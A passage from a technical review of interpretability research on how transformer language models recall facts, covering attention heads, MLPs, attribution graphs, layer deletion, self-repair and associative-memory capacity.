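| Group | What it raises in the Colosseum prompt | Share of the right answer's logit | Increase in loss without it, country prompts |
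|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the Colosseum | 18% | 250% |
| Relation heads | Countries | 24% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with Italy favoured | 27% | 375% |
| MLPs | Countries | 30% | 207% |

The shares cover all ten relations and leave out several components that lowered the answer's score. The last column covers seven prompts about which country a landmark is in. For that column, the researchers removed only each group's direct contribution to the logits, because other components tend to compensate when a whole component is removed.

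Some subject heads still raise "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". For the Colosseum, several subject heads raise "Italy", "Italian" and "Rome", and another, which usually raises the sport an athlete plays, raises "fight".

This differs from the pipeline in which heads use the relation to extract only the matching attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases where the relation had an interpretable effect on how strongly a head attended to the subject. All of these cases involved countries, so the Colosseum prompt may be one of the few where the relation helps select the attribute.

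Relation heads seem to carry almost no information about the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between country prompts with different subjects, the right answer's probability didn't fall on average, although its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. Yet removing these heads' direct contribution did the most damage, raising the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, equivalent to the right answer's probability falling from about 60% to under 2%. Without them, "Italy" loses much of its advantage over words that aren't countries. A component can therefore be essential for producing a fact without containing any information about it, so the damage caused by removing a component is a poor guide to where a model stores the fact.

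The MLPs behave similarly but raise tokens for different countries. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they raised most included "Niger", "Georgia" and the beginning of "Burkina Faso". France did not stand out among them.

### How weak contributions select one answer

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each raise the right answer directly, they must favour different sets of tokens, and their sum must favour the right answer more reliably than they do alone. The following contributions are invented:

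| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Subject head B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Relation head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MLPs | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

"Italy" ranks first overall because it is the only candidate that all four components raise substantially, even though no single component ranks it first. If these candidates were the only tokens, "Italy" would have a probability of 58%. Doubling every contribution would increase this to 85% without changing the order. Removing the relation head and the MLPs would put "Rome" first, even though neither raises "Italy" more than other countries.

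The actual ranking for the Colosseum prompt looks like the result of such a sum. Counting from 0, as the paper does, "Italy" has rank 0, "Albania" 1 and "Rome" 2. Among the other candidates the researchers checked, "Egypt" has rank 13, "Greece" 15, "ancient" 33 and "ruins" 97. "Albania" has little to do with the Colosseum, and "Rome" isn't a country, so a mechanism that strictly required both properties wouldn't rank either of them so high.

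The ranking alone is only suggestive, because "Rome" and "Italy" appear in similar texts and may have similar output vectors. If they do, anything that raises one also raises the other. Less closely related attributes are therefore more useful evidence. For example, "CBE", a British honour, had rank 30 in a prompt about the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor.

The scores of individual heads support the additive account more directly. In the Colosseum prompt, one mixed head in layer 23 adds 1.26 to "Italy" and 0.94 to "Rome". Another, in layer 26, adds 1.07 to "Italy" and 1.21 to "Rome", so alone it would give the wrong answer. Together they put "Italy" ahead by only about 0.19. Relation heads and MLPs, which add more to countries than to cities, can then widen the gap.

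The groups are less distinct than their definitions suggest. About a quarter of what the layer-23 head adds to "Italy" comes from the relation's tokens. When the researchers stopped the earlier relation tokens from reading the subject, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth place in that part of the head's output. So some of the apparent information about the relation was information about the Colosseum that the relation's tokens had read from the subject.

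In the larger Pythia 6.9B, one head attended only to the relation's tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. This preference disappeared when Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. Relation heads that ignore the subject may therefore be more typical of small models. The researchers describe the boundaries between their groups as somewhat arbitrary. Most of their prompts have common words as answers, such as countries and sports.

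For most facts in this dataset, the results suggest that no single component writes the answer. They also suggest that narrowing is largely a by-product of addition and involves little elimination.

### Pushing candidates down

Some components lower the scores of particular tokens. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied prompts with several right answers, such as a request to list three cities in France. After answering "Paris", the model has to name a different French city. It could recall only a new city each time, or recall them all and then suppress those already listed.

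Yan and Jia asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to name three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films by an actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were right and tracked the first token of each. From the middle layers on, the MLPs at the last token promoted all three answers, regardless of which ones the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention suppressed the previous answers and the MLPs promoted them less. The last few layers promoted the answers again, especially new ones.

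To see where the suppression came from, Yan and Jia split the attention output by the token attended to, much as Chughtai and colleagues had done. They found that attention to a previous answer lowered that answer's own score. They also blocked the last token's attention to particular tokens and measured how the MLP outputs changed. From this, they concluded that the MLPs use information about the subject to promote answers and then amplify the suppression that attention begins.

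The first answer gives the clearest evidence of simultaneous recall, because no city is yet on the list for the model to copy. At that point, the MLPs already raised all three cities the model would go on to name. This differs from the finding in Pythia 2.8B that MLPs raise every member of a category almost regardless of the subject. The larger models may do more subject-specific work in their late MLPs, but the longer prompts and different relations could also explain the difference.

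The late suppression narrows the candidates by elimination, but the answers it suppresses appear in the prompt. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" contains nothing that marks Rome as an answer to avoid, so these results don't show that models suppress wrong answers in ordinary recall.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar form of suppression when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. Their 10,000 prompts each began with a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", then repeated "iPhone was developed by". Each prompt was based on a fact that GPT-2 small could recall without the false statement. The model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

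Several heads copied "Google" from the first sentence. Two heads in the last layers also attended to "Google", but they accounted for about 70% of all the contributions favouring the true answer over the false one. They each lowered the score of "Google" by about 1.1 and did little to raise "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%.

Multiplying these two heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by five raised the share of true answers to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from about 30% to 50%. Such a large effect from changing a few attention values shows that some parts of the process are localised. But the change weakens the competing answer and has little effect on the recall of "Apple". It would presumably also interfere when the prompt's statement is true and the model should repeat it.

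### Looking for a fact neuron by neuron

Direct logit attribution gives no credit to the MLPs at the subject tokens, where the model most likely retrieves facts about the subject. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how these MLPs map a name to a fact. They studied Pythia 2.8B on prompts about 1,500 athletes, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and limited the answers to baseball, basketball and American football.

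The researchers first reduced the model to the parts the task needs. Attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from 0) gathers the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert the name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. For two-token names, the researchers could remove the layer-1 MLP and all later attention at the name with little effect on this process. Later heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. Using only the directions that one of those heads reads, the researchers could identify the right sport for 86% of the athletes, while random guessing among the three sports would give 33%.

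Nanda and colleagues then tested two explanations of what happens inside the five MLPs. In the simpler one, some neurons respond only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and directly output everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. Three results contradicted it:

- Replacing only the signals that pass from one of the MLPs to another disrupted the answer, so the layers build on one another's output.
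- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another fact about Jordan.
- Neurons that wrote the sport directly already received an input specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have combined its parts.

The other explanation was that the early MLPs scramble each name into an almost unique code, which later MLPs look up. Scrambling would stop the model from inferring that a "Michael Duncan" plays basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. The vector for a full name contained a large component that an average of similar names couldn't reproduce, which supported this explanation. But a classifier shouldn't be able to predict the sport from a scrambled code, and its accuracy improved steadily through the early layers. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. The researchers rejected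 the strong form of this explanation but thought it might be partly right.

The researchers found one neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players and wrote partly in the baseball direction. But it also responded to other sports-related text, and it partly amplified a signal that was already present. They couldn't assign the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

They argue that this failure is unsurprising, because a table of arbitrary facts has no general rule to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help to work out what George Brett plays. Training only has to find weights that give the right outputs, and the intermediate states need not mean anything beyond the name and a partial version of the answer. Small networks they trained to memorise random labels were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup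 table and studying how later layers use its output. This is a reasonable strategy, but they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out a structure they didn't test. In a later comment, Nanda called the results "fairly negative".

The study is still useful evidence about distributed injection, because it distinguishes layers that each do a necessary step from layers that repeat the same one. When asked whether the five MLPs might do the same computation in parallel, Nanda replied that they didn't seem to, since breaking the connections between them disrupted recall. For these athletes, the lookup is spread over several layers that depend on one another. Those layers are about a sixth of the network's total, and the lookup happens at one token, so it counts as localised at the scale of layers but distributed at the scale of neurons.

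### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace hard-to-interpret neurons with units that are easier to understand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLPs using millions of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

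For a given prompt, they fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature $t$ is then a sum over earlier features, tokens and errors $s$:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. An attribution graph shows these terms as arrows. It extends direct logit attribution from the final scores to every intermediate step, so it can include the contribution of processing at the subject.

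In an 18-layer model, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from the name to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path changed the score of "basketball" a lot but affected the other path much less. This agrees with the additive account, though the negative link to "football" suggests that ordinary recall may also involve some suppression of rival answers.

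*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the active Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. So a chain of lookups and a more direct association can both contribute to the same answer.

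These graphs leave much of the computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with features, the modified model gave the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. Error terms make the graph's outputs match the original model's exactly, but the error terms themselves are unexplained. In one representative graph, about 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms instead of at the prompt's tokens.

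The graphs also treat attention patterns as given. They can show that a head moved information about the Colosseum to "of", but not why it attended to "Colosseum". If a relation affects recall by changing where heads attend, as it does with the country heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, the graphs won't show that influence.

A further limitation is that the cross-layer transcoder may merge repeated contributions into a single step, because one feature can write to many layers. This makes it harder to tell how many layers write a fact. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. In the original model, Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce one another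 over several layers, and the simpler graph would hide this. Separate transcoders keep the layers apart, but they explain less. In the representative graph, 37% of the influence started at the prompt's tokens with separate transcoders, compared with 61% with the cross-layer transcoder.

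## Skipping and rerouting layers

If several layers write the same fact, as the chain of Copenhagen features suggests, a model should still answer correctly without one of them. Researchers test this by deleting a layer, swapping two layers, or sending a vector past several layers at once. Deletion is simple in a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the next layer receives the vector that the deleted layer would have received.

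### Deleting and swapping

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On ordinary text, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, and most of the damage came from changes to the first and last layers. Without the first layer, every model spread its probability over so many tokens that the predictions were useless. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so a layer's contribution seems to matter more than its exact position. Belrose and colleagues had also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text.

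These averages are weak evidence about factual recall. Much ordinary text is easy to predict, so a model could lose many associations between countries and capitals and still keep 95% of its top predictions. Longer answers are also easier to disrupt than single tokens. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve in several written steps. Compounding may explain part of the difference. If a deletion gives each token an independent 5% chance of changing, a 100-token solution has less than a 1% chance of staying unchanged, although not every change is a mistake.

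Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins the tokens of a word or name | Deleting the first layer ruins the output, and early attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that represent meaning | Classifiers detect a word's sense best in middle layers, while the logit lens still shows high entropy |
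| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, entropy falls and neurons that promote specific tokens become more common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer needed and lowers unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens become more common near the end |

The last two stages amount to a version of narrowing. Most of the evidence for them is that changes in what the lens shows occur at the same depths as certain kinds of neurons, but in one experiment Lad and colleagues changed the network itself. They ran a block of five layers twice, and entropy fell below its normal level when the block came from the second half of the network. This fits the idea that late layers eliminate weak candidates, but it would also happen if those layers only enlarged the existing differences between logits. Doubling every logit,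 for example, makes a prediction more confident without removing any candidates. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and note that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### The two halves of the network

Csordás and colleagues looked more closely at what the later layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They first measured the length of each layer's output relative to the vector it is added to:

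$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, but that alone wouldn't produce a sudden drop. The direction of the outputs changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, a layer's output pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that the layer was erasing something. In the second half, it pointed partly along the stream, strengthening what was already there. The measure can't detect new information written at right angles to the stream, so a layer that appears to erase may also be adding information.

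They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the residual stream in the run with the skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction but depend little on one another.

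Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the top. Predictions read out with the logit lens began to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later tokens to use.

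For the Colosseum prompt, this would mean that skipping late layers at "Colosseum" hardly affects the answer at "of", while skipping them at "of" might change it. The attributes rate at the subject's last token keeps rising to the end of the network, but if later tokens barely use what the upper layers write there, much of this late enrichment may not contribute to recall.

"Refines" may be too weak a word for what happens at the last token during recall. *Relation Before Entity* reports that in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, information about the subject reaches the last token at around layers 18 to 20. The step that singles out Italy would then fall in the second half of the network. Most of Csordás and colleagues' measurements come from ten GSM8K problems, so the turning point for facts may lie elsewhere. They also tested questions that chain several facts together, using 20 examples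 for each number of steps, and found no sign that longer chains use deeper layers.

Larger models don't seem to use their extra layers for a new kind of work. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower 1.5B model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that the change from erasing to strengthening stays at nearly the same relative depth as models grow. The number of layers involved in recalling a fact may therefore depend partly on how many layers the model has.

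### Compensation after damage

A model may still perform well after losing a component because the component did little, or because other components compensated for the loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a clear case of compensation in GPT-2 small. They studied prompts that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Three attention heads, which they call name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences with unrelated names, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. They labelled the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

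In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a somewhat larger loss from removing the three main heads, with the lead falling from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects of all the heads. To find backups systematically, they remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, because a backup that does nothing in a normal run looks just like an irrelevant head.

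This task involves copying a name from the prompt, but compensation also occurs in factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time at the last token by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which they call the hydra effect. Late MLPs, which often lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two responses together restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

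The two responses have different implications for what a component normally does. The following figures are invented. In both cases, attention layer A adds 1.0 to the logit of "Italy", and removing A lowers that logit by only 0.3:

| | Normal run | After removing A | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head B | A adds 1.0, B adds 0 | B adds 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Erasing MLP M | A adds 1.0, M subtracts 0.7 | M subtracts 0 | 0.3 |

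If there is a backup, removing A understates its normal role, because A supplied the whole 1.0 in the intact model. If there is an erasing MLP, 0.3 is the correct net effect, because M cancels the rest of A's contribution in every normal run. Direct logit attribution is misleading in this case because it credits A with the full 1.0. McGrath and colleagues found that attention accounted for more of the response in earlier layers, but when they removed attention at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from erasing MLPs. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a fact has a backup.

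Some compensation happens without any head or MLP responding to the removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models on general text. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so the rescaling before unembedding enlarges every remaining contribution. They estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Total compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They also point out that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text. These heads may have the same function as the main ones but be less active in sentences like the one about Mary because the main heads have already copied the name.

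Does a compensating component switch on after damage, or was it already active? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, addressed this by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set those neurons to a strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ supported the right verdict:

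$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

As the signal weakens, a backup component's effect on the verdict should stay flat until the component switches on and then rise, while the effect of a component that always responds to the signal should follow a straight line. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the values in between fairly well. In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, meaning that a stronger signal made the component oppose the verdict more or support it less.

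These results favour the erasing explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. In addition, the information concentrated in one or two neurons is the true-or-false verdict. Those neurons could represent "true" for a statement about the Colosseum without storing anything about Italy.

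Correction is common in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more. When they removed the output, the next layer's output often pointed partly in the removed direction, especially early in the network.

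Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. If the features were attributes of the Colosseum, the layers would be narrowing them down by elimination, but the researchers haven't tested this idea. It also doesn't explain why models in general tolerate deleted layers, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still tolerates the loss of most middle layers.

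### Minimal paths for a single fact

Deleting one layer shows whether the model can do without it, but not which layers would be enough. Hochman and colleagues searched for small sets of layers that can process a subject well enough for the model to state one fact about it. They call such a set a minimal path. Their method combines two operations on the vectors at the subject's tokens.

*Lock* copies the subject's vectors from the output of one layer into all higher layers, so they are not processed further. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers correctly after this copying.

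*Isolate* tests whether a list of layers is enough to produce the model's answer about a subject. It feeds the subject's embedding directly into the first listed layer, and each listed layer's output directly into the next. At the layers in between, the subject's positions hold vectors from a run on a prompt about someone else. If the model still gives the same answer, the listed layers are enough.

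For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the correct answer is "German", and the other run uses "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the answer is "English". The search works as follows:

1. Locking shows that no processing of Merkel's name is needed after layer 9.
2. Starting from the embedding, the search looks for the longest possible jump. If the embedding goes straight to layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump fails. Layer 4 is the highest layer that still gives "German".
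3. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8.
4. The search continues in this way until it reaches layer 9 or finds that locking an earlier layer's output is already enough.

In this example, Merkel's embedding skips the first layer, while the rest of the prompt passes through it as usual. Lad and colleagues got disastrous results when they deleted that layer, but they deleted it for every token.

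Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts for each model. They then repeated it to look for deeper alternatives, without requiring the path to end by the layer identified through locking.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, primary | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
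| Average skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Final vector not enough by itself | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

Primary paths end earlier, relative to the network's depth, than the layers that causal tracing identified in GPT-2 XL. The search found an alternative path that differed from the primary one for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. The layers are also partly interchangeable, since joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one made a new working path for 35.4% of Llama's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's.

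For the last row of the table, Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the path's final vector but replaced the subject's earlier vectors with another subject's. The model often failed, so later tokens must sometimes read the subject at intermediate layers, before the path is complete. About 15% of paths needed the correct subject to be readable at the first layer. Perhaps the subject's identity reaches the relation's tokens early and some of the retrieval happens there, as the experiments on "Mozart's mother" suggested.

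### Skipped layers, required layers and spare routes

Hochman and colleagues conclude that factual retrieval is non-contiguous, distributed and redundant. The evidence for each part differs in strength.

In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths are non-contiguous, meaning they skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. If the layers are numbered from 0, an average Llama path uses 4.9 of the about 5.6 layers available before it ends. In Llama, then, the subject usually passes through every layer up to an early stopping point. The large gaps appear mainly in the alternative paths.

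The evidence that facts are distributed across layers is that most paths need several layers, but a layer can be needed without storing the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow for three roles: a layer may extract part of the answer from its weights, prepare the subject for that extraction, or convert the result into a usable form. Preparation is a serious possibility in Llama because its paths run through the earliest layers, where models join the parts of a name. Nanda and colleagues found this for athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B. Most layers in a five-layer path could be preparing the subject, with only one or two storing the country or language.

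Hochman and colleagues tried to detect the point at which a name is complete by inserting the subject's vector into another prompt and checking whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for a vector somewhere along only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. They infer that recall doesn't require a detectable stage at which the model has identified the subject. But a vector can identify Merkel without making the model spell out her name, so the result doesn't rule out that some layers prepare the name. A more direct test would compare the paths for many facts about the same person. Layers needed for every fact probably prepare the name, while layers needed for only some are more likely to store the facts.

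The alternative paths are good evidence that a model can reach the same answer through different sets of layers. They don't necessarily show that it stores separate copies of the fact, because two paths count as different even if they share most of their layers. Where the paths end also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped inserting another subject's vectors between the path's layers, path lengths hardly changed, but the average alternative path in Llama ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. They suggest that the conflicting information in those vectors had forced the model to compute the answer earlier. The search also favours long jumps, which helps explain why alternative paths skip so many layers.

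The alternative routes also don't show what happens in a normal run. To create one, the researchers may have to feed a barely processed name into a layer that normally receives a highly processed vector. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave unexpectedly in states like this that did not occur in training. Hochman and colleagues say the alternative routes may be leftovers from training. But their greedy search tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so it probably misses many other paths.

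Both searches also classify a layer as unnecessary if the right answer still ranks first without it. A layer that raises the lead of "German" over "English" from 2 to 4 logits would be classified this way, even though it writes information about the fact in every normal run. To test whether an intact model uses the layers found only in the alternative path, researchers could remove them one at a time, only at the subject's tokens, and measure how that lead changes.

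## Why facts spread across layers in training, and attempts to confine them

Experiments on trained models can show that several layers contribute to recalling a fact, but not why training produced that arrangement. To study the causes, researchers calculate how many random facts a small model can hold, train small models to check the calculation, and track larger models as they learn.

### Storing many facts in one matrix

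The linear associative memory described earlier, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$, returns the value $v_i$ for a subject's key $k_i$, plus parts of other values if their keys overlap with it. Suppose the Colosseum has the key (1, 0, 0), the Eiffel Tower (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the Louvre (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the values for "Italy" and "France" have length one and are at right angles. The matrix first stores the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, then the Louvre as well:

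| Key | Score of "Italy" | Score of "France" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, before the Louvre is added | 1 | 0.6 | Italy |
| Colosseum, afterwards | 1 | 1.2 | France |
| Eiffel Tower, afterwards | 0.6 | 1.36 | France |
| Louvre, afterwards | 0.6 | 1.36 | France |

The Colosseum's own pair is still in the matrix, but two smaller errors now add up to more than the right answer. A better choice of weights could separate these three keys. With more subjects than dimensions, a matrix generally can't return every value exactly, but recall only requires that the right answer score highest.

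Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved how many pairs can meet this weaker condition. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i (v_y\cdot v_i)(k_i\cdot k_x)$$

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. If $y$ is the right answer, one term equals 1. The other terms are about $1/d$ in size with random signs, so for $N$ pairs they add up to about $\sqrt N/d$. This error stays small while $N$ is well below $d^2$. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 17 million pairs, reduced by some logarithmic factors, compared with 4,096 pairs if all the embeddings are at right angles. The matrix has $d^2$ weights, so its capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for MLPs, and the memories they trained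 reached both rates.

The proof for a single matrix assumes that every subject has a different answer. Questions about countries violate this assumption because many subjects share an answer. The errors then add up on the shared answer, as they do for France above, and capacity may fall to about $d$.

Researchers call this use of overlapping directions superposition. It lets a model represent more items than it has dimensions, but causes some interference between them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple MLP memory that avoids overlap by keeping all embeddings at right angles. It uses three neurons for every possible pairing of a subject with an answer, so with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and ten relations, it needs 3 million neurons to store 10,000 facts. With overlapping embeddings, the number of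 weights only has to grow nearly in proportion to the number of facts.

Superposition spreads each pair over a whole matrix, but it doesn't explain why a fact would involve several layers, because this model stores all its pairs in one matrix.

### Sharing storage between attention and MLPs

Nichani and colleagues next studied a one-layer transformer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the matching answer. No two relations share a possible answer. The researchers proved that the model can answer every prompt correctly if it has roughly as many attention weights, or as many MLP weights, as there are facts, provided the other dimensions are large enough.

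The two proofs use different mechanisms. In the attention-only version, the heads map "Colosseum" to the sum of all its attributes and "country" to the sum of all countries. The model outputs "Italy" because it is the only token in both sums. This is close to the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, so their result need not be specific to that model. In the version with an MLP, attention only combines the two embeddings, and the MLP looks up the answer for that combination.

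In experiments, the number of facts a model could memorise grew linearly with its total number of weights, for many splits between attention and MLP. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, extra attention weights could make up for having fewer MLP weights. Storing facts in only one kind of component therefore has little advantage in training when the other has room.

Limited capacity is also a reason for facts to occupy many components in a large model. If each relation has eight possible answers, every fact takes at least three bits, and a model that has to learn as many facts as possible can't leave most of its weights unused. But capacity doesn't explain redundancy, and it counts against complete duplicates, since a second copy of every fact would take up space that could hold new ones.

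### Putting the answers in the subject's vector

Nichani and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and random. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn them and found a different solution. In their construction, each subject's embedding consists of one block per relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. The Colosseum's embedding would have one block for Italy, one for Rome and one for the year of its completion. The MLP only selects the block for the relation being queried and stores no facts itself.

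For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, this needs an embedding dimension of about $R \log N$. The total number of parameters is still similar to that of a memory in the MLP, because the embedding table has a row for every subject. The facts are now stored in this lookup table instead of in the MLP's weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training produces this solution by training one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with learned embeddings memorised all the facts when they had 128 or more dimensions, while those with fixed embeddings needed 512. In the models with learned embeddings, a linear map for each relation could recover the answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly.

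In their best test, they froze the trained model, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated new subject embeddings from the linear maps. The MLP then answered many questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old facts would have failed, and the models with fixed embeddings did fail.

When a model is too small, the two theories predict different mistakes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with 48 dimensions that answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the right subject, like answering "Rome" when asked for the Colosseum's country. A model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy did this in 39% of its errors. These percentages may not carry over to language, because in this task any entity could be the answer to any relation. In real text, the word "country" rules out most of a landmark's other attributes.

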